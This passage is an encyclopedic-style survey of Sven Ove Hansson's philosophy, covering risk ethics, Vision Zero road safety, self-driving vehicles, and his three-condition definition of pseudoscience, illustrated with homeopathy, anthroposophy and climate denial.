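The plant's neighbours would probably never be able to show that it had harmed them. By Hansson's rule of thumb, studies of human populations reliably detect only increases of about 10% or more in the frequency of a disease. For a common cause of death with a lifetime risk of about 10%, such as lung cancer, an added risk of 1 in 100 can therefore go unnoticed. The plant's yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 adds up to about 7 in 10,000 over 70 years, which is about fourteen times smaller.

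The type of disease matters as well. Hansson imagines three chemicals that each cause cancer in 5 out of 1,000 people. The first causes a liver cancer that is otherwise very rare, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises leukaemia from 10 cases to 15, which shows up in the statistics, but nobody can tell which five patients the chemical made ill. The third raises lung cancer from 100 cases to 105, an increase that nobody can distinguish from chance.

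Proposals for a negligible risk of death usually lie between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, two to four orders of magnitude below the smallest risks that scientists can detect. Hansson calls this difference the ethical gap. In 1996 the Health Physics Society, an American radiation-protection association, recommended against numerical risk estimates below certain doses because nobody could detect any effect at such low doses. Hansson considers that position untenable. One remedy is to set exposure limits well below the lowest dose with a detectable effect, by a factor of 1,000 if the gap is three orders of magnitude.

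He also separates the evidence needed for a scientific conclusion from the evidence needed for action. Scientists are right to demand strong proof before they add a claim to the textbooks. But if tests on a new chemical give scientific grounds for suspicion without proving harm, a government may restrict it. Similarly, a mechanic who suspects a fault in an aircraft's engine does not wait for proof before grounding the aircraft. Hansson understands the precautionary principle narrowly, as permission to act on reasonable scientific suspicion, and distinguishes it from a general rule to be careful.

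### Who decides, who gains and who is at risk

In 2007, Hansson and Hélène Hermansson turned his approach into a working method, using examples from the railways. They identified three roles that occur in almost every decision about risk: the people at risk, the people who benefit and the people who decide. An analyst asks seven questions about the relations between these groups, including whether the people at risk share in the benefits, whether they have the relevant information, and whether the decision-maker profits from other people's exposure.

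In the plant example, the owner decides and benefits, and the neighbours do neither. That should worry the analyst even if the risk is small. The case would be different if the neighbours jointly owned the plant and had voted to run it, although the expected number of deaths would be the same.

The later version, in Hansson (2018), *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, has three steps. The analyst first sorts the people concerned into the three roles, which can overlap. She then classifies the roles in more detail and looks for ethically problematic combinations. Finally, she weighs risks and benefits for each individual and examines their distribution, the rights at stake and who has power over whom. She also considers experts and journalists, who influence risk decisions without necessarily belonging to any of the main groups.

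Hansson presents the method as a supplement to ordinary risk analysis, which seems right because the method cannot estimate probabilities. It also has no formula for combining the results of the last step, so two careful analysts can reach different conclusions about the plant. But both would have to discuss the neighbours separately from the owner.

### The casino and the jungle

The discussion so far has assumed that the probabilities are known. Hansson (2009), in *From the casino to the jungle*, argues that they seldom are. A gambler at a roulette table knows the odds, but someone about to enter an unknown jungle does not even know what dangers it contains. Most decisions are more like entering the jungle. Hansson called it the "tuxedo fallacy" to treat them as if they took place in a casino.

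Experts can make this mistake too. When a specialist says that the chance of an accident is one in a million, a layperson has to add the chance that the specialist is wrong, which may be much larger. Hansson therefore does not regard public distrust of experts' risk estimates as irrational in itself. His argument does not justify any particular case of distrust, and he has spent much of his career defending established science against people who reject it.

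Engineers have long protected people against dangers nobody has thought of. They build bridges to carry two or three times the heaviest expected load. They replace a flammable material with one that cannot burn, which also removes the danger from sources of ignition they failed to foresee. They put several barriers in a row, so that the later ones still work if the first fails.

The barriers also show how a calculation can mislead. If three safety valves each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, multiplication gives a one in a billion chance that all three fail. But one fire can destroy all three if they are in the same factory hall, and a technician can make the same mistake on each. Hansson concludes that these engineering practices manage uncertainty better than probabilistic risk analysis, which he still considers useful as long as other methods supplement it. But extra safety costs money,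 and an engineer who knows that something unexpected may happen still doesn't know whether to make a bridge twice or three times as strong as necessary.

Taking unknown dangers seriously creates a problem, because people can imagine almost any new technology leading to disaster. In "Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies" (2011), Hansson tests such arguments by looking for an opposite possibility with equally good support. Suppose someone opposes research on very small machines because it might lead to a new weapon. The research might also lead to a defence against existing weapons. If there is no more reason to expect one than the other, the possibility of the weapon is no argument against the research. The opponent needs a reason to take the weapon more seriously than the defence, such as a known mechanism by which the weapon could work. The test is harder to use when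 the imagined disaster is much larger than the imagined benefit, because equal support no longer means that the two cancel out.

### Vision Zero

Road traffic is Hansson's standard example of people exchanging risks, but the exchange is uneven. A child on a pavement faces danger from drivers without endangering them. Although she may benefit from ambulances and deliveries, an equitable traffic system would presumably have to protect her better than most existing systems do.

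The Swedish parliament unanimously adopted Vision Zero in 1997, with the long-term goal of no deaths or serious injuries in road traffic. Until then, planners had relied heavily on cost-benefit analysis and blamed road users for about 95% of crashes. The new policy gave the main responsibility to the people who design roads and vehicles, on the ground that drivers will always make mistakes. Roundabouts, a typical measure, tend to cause more crashes than traffic lights, but at lower speeds, so fewer people die. Another measure is the seat-belt reminder. Krafft and colleagues (2006) observed 3,000 Swedish drivers and found that 82.3% wore a belt in cars without a reminder and 98.9% in cars with one.

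Critics called the goal irrational because nobody can achieve it. Management textbooks recommend attainable goals, since people lose heart when they find they cannot succeed. Holger Rosencrantz, Karin Edvardsson and Hansson replied in "Vision Zero – Is it irrational?" (2007) that people must be able to approach a goal, but need not be able to reach it fully. Political movements have worked for freedom and equality for centuries without expecting to finish. This is a good answer as long as road deaths keep falling. If they stopped falling for many years, the worry about motivation would be harder to dismiss.

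The road-safety researcher Rune Elvik had made a different objection in 1999. He argued that money spent on preventing the last few road deaths is not available for hospitals, so an uncompromising Vision Zero could increase total deaths. Henok Girma Abebe, Edvardsson Björnberg and Hansson replied in a 2022 review of the arguments against the policy. They pointed out that its supporters accept compromises but regard them as temporary and unsatisfactory. The police work in the same way, since nobody tells them to aim for an economically optimal number of homicides.

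The comparison explains why a government might refuse to call any number of deaths acceptable. But a road authority cannot use it to decide how much to spend this year, and on that question Elvik's argument is still largely persuasive.

The three authors were less receptive to the charge of paternalism. The sociologist Beate Elvebakk had made it against alcohol interlocks, which stop a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. The authors replied that a drunk driver also endangers other people, so an interlock does not only protect him from himself. They took complaints about policing in New York more seriously. Do Lee reported that the city had used its version of Vision Zero against immigrant delivery workers, confiscating more than 900 electric bicycles and issuing nearly 1,800 court summonses in 2017, despite little evidence that the bicycles caused serious injuries. The authors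 accepted this as a valid criticism of how cities carry out the policy, but not of the policy itself.

Hansson had also defended his views on road safety in the journal *Philosophical Papers*, in "Making Road Traffic Safer: Reply to Ori" (2014).

### Self-driving vehicles

Much of the philosophical writing on self-driving cars is about whether a car that cannot avoid killing someone should, for example, kill a pedestrian or its passenger. In *Self-Driving Vehicles* (2021), Hansson, the road-safety specialist Matts-Åke Belin and the philosopher Björn Lundgren call this focus extremely narrow and the scenarios improbable. They instead discuss problems that a traffic authority is likely to face.

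People may tolerate fewer accidents from a driverless car than from a human driver, which could delay vehicles that would make the roads much safer. This is slightly awkward for supporters of Vision Zero, who also refuse to call any death acceptable. But the Vision Zero strategy is to adopt each improvement while still working to prevent the remaining deaths, so it gives no reason to keep a more dangerous system until a perfect one is available.

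If passengers can pay for a faster journey, rich and poor may end up travelling in separate traffic systems. Hansson and colleagues also expect children travelling alone to ignore instructions to wear a seat belt, among others, and companies or political groups to send passengers messages based on their routes. Criminals could hack into a car and make it crash, or use one to deliver a bomb.

Geoff Keeling's *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019) had already rejected four arguments for ignoring trolley dilemmas, including the argument that such situations will not happen. Improbable cases can be useful for testing a moral principle, and Hansson uses one himself, the repairman in the leaking factory. He and Keeling therefore disagree mostly about how much attention the dilemmas deserve. An engineer who programs a car to brake or change lanes also distributes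 small risks among passengers, cyclists and pedestrians on every ordinary journey.

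## Defining pseudoscience and arguing against it

Hansson began arguing publicly against pseudoscience before he held an academic post. In 1982, while still working for the Social Democrats, he became founding chairperson of *Vetenskap och Folkbildning* (roughly "Science and Popular Education"), known in English as the Swedish Skeptics. He led the association until 1988 and, by his own account, left its board in 2013. In January 2016 he was editing its journal, *Folkvett*, and he was still writing for it in 2022.

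Some of his articles there are reports from the field. *Klimatförnekare i farten* ("Climate deniers on the move"; Hansson, 2018) describes a two-day conference that Klimatsans, a Swedish association opposed to mainstream climate science, held in Mölndal. Nearly all the participants were male pensioners. One of the organisers explained that pensioners, unlike younger people, can "speak freely". In a 2020 *New Scientist* interview about such conferences, Hansson advised well-known people not to attend because their names would give the event status (KTH, *Interview about new forms of climate science denial*, 2020).

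He has also looked for pseudoscience inside universities. In 1998–1999 he and his doctoral student Per Sandin collected Swedish cases from the previous two decades. A geologist had taught university courses in dowsing, the supposed art of finding water with a rod. A major university had approved a master's thesis in psychology that supported astrology, and the two students who wrote it then became astrologers. Hansson accepts that few academics promote pseudoscience, but thinks those few do great harm by making it look respectable. His worst example is the denial by a former South African government that HIV causes AIDS. This denial, which American and European academics had promoted, led to more than 300,000 deaths.

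Martin Gustafsson, a philosopher at Stockholm University, thinks that the association exaggerates the threats to science, and that its respect for scientific authority conflicts with the Enlightenment ideal of thinking for oneself. Hansson wrote in 2007 that the association has no common view of science, and that he had never come across a positivist there, although critics had sometimes called it full of them. This does not address Gustafsson's criticism, which is harder to dismiss because Hansson's own definition of pseudoscience leaves the decisive judgement to specialists.

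### Three conditions

In 1983, Hansson published a checklist of seven warning signs of pseudoscience, including belief in authority, experiments that nobody else can repeat, and handpicked examples. He moved on to a definition in "Defining Pseudo-Science" (1996). His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008), which he last revised in July 2025, goes through these steps again.

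Hansson began with the common idea that pseudoscience is non-science whose supporters try to make it look scientific, but he found this too broad. A biochemist who does sloppy experiments on all sorts of subjects is a bad scientist, but few people would call her work pseudoscience. They would if she did one sloppy experiment after another and always concluded that a certain protein has a role in muscle contraction that no other scientist accepts, because she would then be promoting a doctrine.

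Hansson revised the definition in "Cutting the Gordian Knot of Demarcation" (2009) and again in a chapter published in 2013. In the 2013 version, a statement is pseudoscientific if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. It concerns a matter within science in the broad sense.
2. It is so unreliable that nobody can trust it at all.
3. It belongs to a doctrine that its leading proponents try to present as the most reliable knowledge on the subject.

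"Science in the broad sense" corresponds to the German *Wissenschaft*, which includes the humanities. Holocaust denial therefore counts as pseudoscience, although historians are not scientists in the usual English sense. The condition excludes subjects that academics do not study systematically, so being completely wrong about how to hold a violin bow does not make someone a pseudoscientist. *Scientific Expertise is Needed to Identify Pseudoscience* (Hansson 2024) gives conjuring and violin playing as examples of such subjects.

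The second condition excludes ordinary errors. Misdating a dinosaur species by a couple of million years is a much smaller mistake than claiming, as a creationist might, that dinosaurs lived alongside the first humans. The condition also excludes research that is reliable but pointless, such as taking hundreds of water samples from a lake where nothing varies, and correct passages in creationist books, such as an accurate description of the structure of DNA.

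The third condition is needed to exclude honest mistakes, which can be very large. A scientist whose instrument failed may publish worthless measurements, but she is not defending a doctrine. Nor is a cheat who invents data to further his career. He will usually make his results agree with accepted theory, because surprising results attract attention. The condition also excludes a believer who rejects evolution purely as a matter of personal faith. It does cover a preacher who tells people not to trust science and denies that humans share ancestors with other primates, because he offers his teaching as a better guide to the facts, even though he doesn't call it science.

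Hansson thinks the doctrine matters because it protects the error from correction. The German physician Samuel Hahnemann invented homeopathy in the 1790s, on the principle that repeated dilution makes a drug stronger. Physicians have since given up most of the other useless treatments of that time, but homeopathy survived even the nineteenth-century calculations showing that not one molecule of the drug would remain. The only plausible explanation Hansson can find is that followers of the doctrine learn to reject the methods that would refute it.

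In "With All This Pseudoscience, Why So Little Pseudotechnology?" (2020), Hansson asked why people talk so much less about pseudotechnology than about pseudoscience. He defined pseudotechnology as supposed technology that cannot be made to work because its principles are wrong. Part of his answer is that users usually find out when a technology doesn't work. The owner of a perpetual motion machine can see that it has stopped, while a patient who takes a homeopathic remedy for a cold will get better with or without it.

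### Popper and the articles in *Nature*

The best-known rival to Hansson's definition is Karl Popper's criterion of falsifiability, under which a statement is scientific only if some conceivable observation would contradict it. Hansson objects that many pseudosciences pass this test. Astrology was one of Popper's standard examples of pseudoscience, yet researchers have tested its predictions and refuted them. Popper, who knew of the objection, replied that a doctrine loses its scientific status when its supporters refuse to accept a refutation, which brings him fairly close to Hansson's third condition. In 1981, his criterion helped defenders of science teaching win a case against creationists in an American court.

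Hansson went on to check whether scientists work as Popper recommended. In *Falsificationism Falsified* (2006), he examined the 70 contributions that *Nature* published as "articles" in 2000, on subjects including the orientation of the Egyptian pyramids and the temperature of the cosmic background radiation. According to *Falsification*, a piece from the American Council on Science and Health, he chose this category because it has the highest status in the journal. He looked for studies that refuted a hypothesis that was easier to refute than to confirm, and found one among the 70.

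The mathematician Ulf Persson objected in *Is Falsification Falsifiable?* (2016) that Hansson had taken Popper too literally, and that other readings of the same articles agree fully with falsification. The dispute is partly about what the survey measured. Its figure of one in 70 is strong evidence that leading research, at least as published, seldom consists of refuting hypotheses. But a claim can be falsifiable without anyone having falsified it, so the figure is weak evidence against Popper's line between science and other things, and astrology is a better argument against it.

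### Promoting a false theory, or denying a sound one

In *Vetenskapsförnekarna* ("The science deniers"), Hansson (2016) explained to readers of *Folkvett* that academic interest in science denial grew out of researchers' frustration with the influence of climate "sceptics", particularly in American politics. A year later, in "Science denial as a form of pseudoscience", he divided pseudoscience into two kinds. Supporters of astrology or homeopathy mainly want to promote a theory of their own, while science deniers mainly want to bring down an established one, such as relativity theory or the finding that tobacco causes disease, and often offer little to replace it.

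The two groups treat established science differently. Homeopaths tend to say their teaching is compatible with it. Deniers claim that scientists disagree when they do not, as opponents of relativity already did in the 1930s. In *Dealing with climate science denialism* (2018), Hansson wrote that deniers are much more inclined than promoters of other pseudoscience to seek conflict with genuine science. Many doctrines have features of both groups. Creationists want to uphold a literal reading of Genesis, but they put so much of their effort into attacking evolution that Hansson classes creationism as mainly denial.

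More controversially, Hansson argued in 2020 that social constructivism, which treats scientific findings as products of social forces, had contributed to climate science denial. His criticism extended to the anthropologist Mary Douglas's cultural theory, whose supporters replied that his evidence did not withstand closer inspection and that the theory had helped people understand climate change.

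### Anthroposophy

Anthroposophy, the movement behind the Waldorf schools, follows the teachings of Rudolf Steiner (1861–1925), who described a world full of spiritual beings that influence it. Hansson published "Is Anthroposophy Science?" in the journal *Conceptus* in 1991, and he now lists anthroposophy among the pseudosciences. He returned to the movement in "Anthroposophical Climate Science Denial" (2022). A shorter Swedish version in *Antroposoferna och klimatvetenskapen* (2022) illustrates the definition of pseudoscience with examples.

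In 2019 the anthroposophist Andreas Neider accepted that the climate is changing and suggested meditation as one way to protect it. He relied on a 1906 talk in which Steiner said rhythmic breathing and inner work of the soul reduce the carbon dioxide in a person's breath.

The first condition is easy to check, because the content of people's breath is a question for physiologists. On the second, Hansson reports that meditation slightly reduces the carbon dioxide people breathe out, but by no more than inactivity and relaxed muscles can explain. Nothing in biology supports Steiner's further claim that Indian yogis purify their breath so well that they can live for a long time in caves without fresh air.

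The third condition depends on how leading anthroposophists present Steiner's teaching. In 2014, the movement's main journal, *Das Goetheanum*, published an article by Michael Kalisch arguing that nobody had demonstrated the greenhouse effect. One of his reasons was that Steiner had not mentioned it. Kalisch was treating Steiner as a better source on the atmosphere than the people who measure it. Neider's claim about meditation rests on the same authority, so it meets all three conditions.

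Kalisch had been attacking climate science for years. When Al Gore won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2007, the journal responded with an article in which Kalisch called everything Gore said one-sided, exaggerated, misleading or wrong. Elsewhere he described the UN climate panel's computer models as a fraud invented by Ahriman, one of anthroposophy's devils. Another anthroposophist, Werner Schmötzer, published two books in 2012 that attributed global warming to "cosmic cycles" connected with the circling of the Earth's axis. One turn takes about 25,700 years, so it is a poor explanation for a change within a single lifetime. A year later, Schmötzer became a member of the astronomy section at the movement's headquarters.

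Hansson explains anthroposophical attacks on climate science by saying that climate models contain only material causes and leave no room for spirits. This can only be part of the explanation, since the same is true of models in every other natural science. He also reports that *Das Goetheanum* stopped publishing Kalisch on the climate after 2014 and now writes favourably about the school-strike movement Fridays for Future, though other anthroposophical writers still attack climate science. Anthroposophists can evidently accept the greenhouse effect without giving up anthroposophy, so the case for calling it a pseudoscience cannot rest on their views about climate alone.

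Anthroposophists themselves have debated whether anthroposophy is a science in its own right, as Steiner claimed. In 2011 the journal *Research on Steiner Education* opened a forum on the question, which Dahlin (2011) introduced in *Forum*. In the same issue, Schieren (2011), in *The scientific credibility of anthroposophy*, called this the crucial question for the movement in the twenty-first century. According to the website Defending Steiner, Steiner opposed the materialist philosophy people drew from natural science, never the study of nature. That may be a fair account of his intentions, but it does not support the claim that yogis can do without fresh air, which is about bodies and oxygen.

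### Is one definition possible?

In 1983 the American philosopher Larry Laudan argued that philosophers should stop trying to separate science from pseudoscience. He thought the sciences were too varied to share any lasting feature that marks them off as knowledge. Massimo Pigliucci quotes his advice to "drop terms like 'pseudo-science'". Many philosophers lost interest in the subject, but it revived with *Philosophy of Pseudoscience* (2013), which Pigliucci edited with Maarten Boudry and which contains Hansson's chapter.

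Hansson replies that Laudan made two assumptions that nobody needs to accept. The first is that the line between science and pseudoscience must never move. Holding that Newton's laws apply at every speed was good science in the eighteenth century, but it isn't for someone today who knows about relativity. The second is that philosophers must be able to draw the line without expert knowledge. Some climate deniers attribute global warming to changes in the sun's radiation, and only a technical analysis of the data can show that they are wrong.

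Moreno Paulon, who defended Laudan in 2023, proposed calling such doctrines "unjustified beliefs" or "disproven theories". Hansson replied that critics would still need the same analysis before they could use either label. He also rejected Paulon's description of the distinction as political. If it were political, he argued, creationists could demand equal time in schools, as they have done.

This is convincing against Laudan, but a reader who wants to know whether a treatment is pseudoscience has to ask the experts, and the definition does not identify them. Hansson would send her to medical scientists, while a homeopath would send her to other homeopaths, so she needs some idea of which fields are reliable before she can choose between them. Hansson accepts part of this objection. *La définition de la pseudoscience chez Sven Ove Hansson* (Debray, 2023) explains that Hansson thinks a definition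 cannot both cover every case and be directly applicable, because research methods differ between fields and change over time.

Many philosophers prefer lists of symptoms because they are easier to use, but the lists have grown long. Martin Mahner listed twenty criteria and thought there might be as many as fifty, and Angelo Fasce collected seventy from earlier lists. Hansson considers that too many to work with. *Diagnosing pseudoscience in real life (a tribute to Sven Ove Hansson)* (Boudry 2019) offers a way to shorten them. A theory can go wrong in countless ways, but there are far fewer ways to make a bad theory look well supported. Its defenders have to explain away refutations and find easy confirmations, and an outsider can learn to notice both. Boudry accepts Hansson's definition and derives his symptoms from it, so the two approaches are compatible. The reader with the doubtful treatment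 can look for these symptoms before she asks an expert.

The philosopher Kåre Letrud objected that Hansson had defined only pseudoscientific statements. Critics would then have to examine these one at a time, he argued, when they could reject a whole discipline by refuting its core claims. In his 2020 reply, Hansson admitted that he should also have defined "a pseudoscience". He defined it as a doctrine that contains at least one utterly unreliable statement on a scientific matter and whose major proponents present it as the most reliable knowledge available. He chose "doctrine" over "discipline" because a subject area such as biology cannot be false, even if some biologists are badly wrong.

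Hansson did not think it was enough to refute the core claims of a pseudoscience. Homeopaths seldom advertise the theory of dilution. They tell customers that a particular remedy works, so refuting the theory will not put off customers who have never heard of it. One such remedy, sold for grief and panic, is made by diluting a piece of the Berlin Wall to a hundredth two hundred times over.

Stéphanie Debray tests the definition with two further cases from homeopathy. In the first, a man says only that science has proved homeopathic pills better than a placebo under certain conditions. He does not claim to have the most reliable knowledge, so Debray concludes that the definition wrongly fails to count his statement as pseudoscience. Hansson could reply that his third condition concerns the doctrine's leading proponents, not everyone who repeats it. But Debray also doubts that all proponents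 of homeopathy claim so much, and if the leading ones claimed less, the definition would no longer cover homeopathy, even though the pills would be no more effective.

In her second case, a scientist fabricates data to show that homeopathy works. Hansson's definition counts this as pseudoscience, although he wanted to keep fraud separate. This objection is weaker, because he excludes only fraud that serves no doctrine. He considers Andrew Wakefield, the British doctor who spread false claims about the MMR vaccine, guilty of pseudoscience, quackery and fraud at once.
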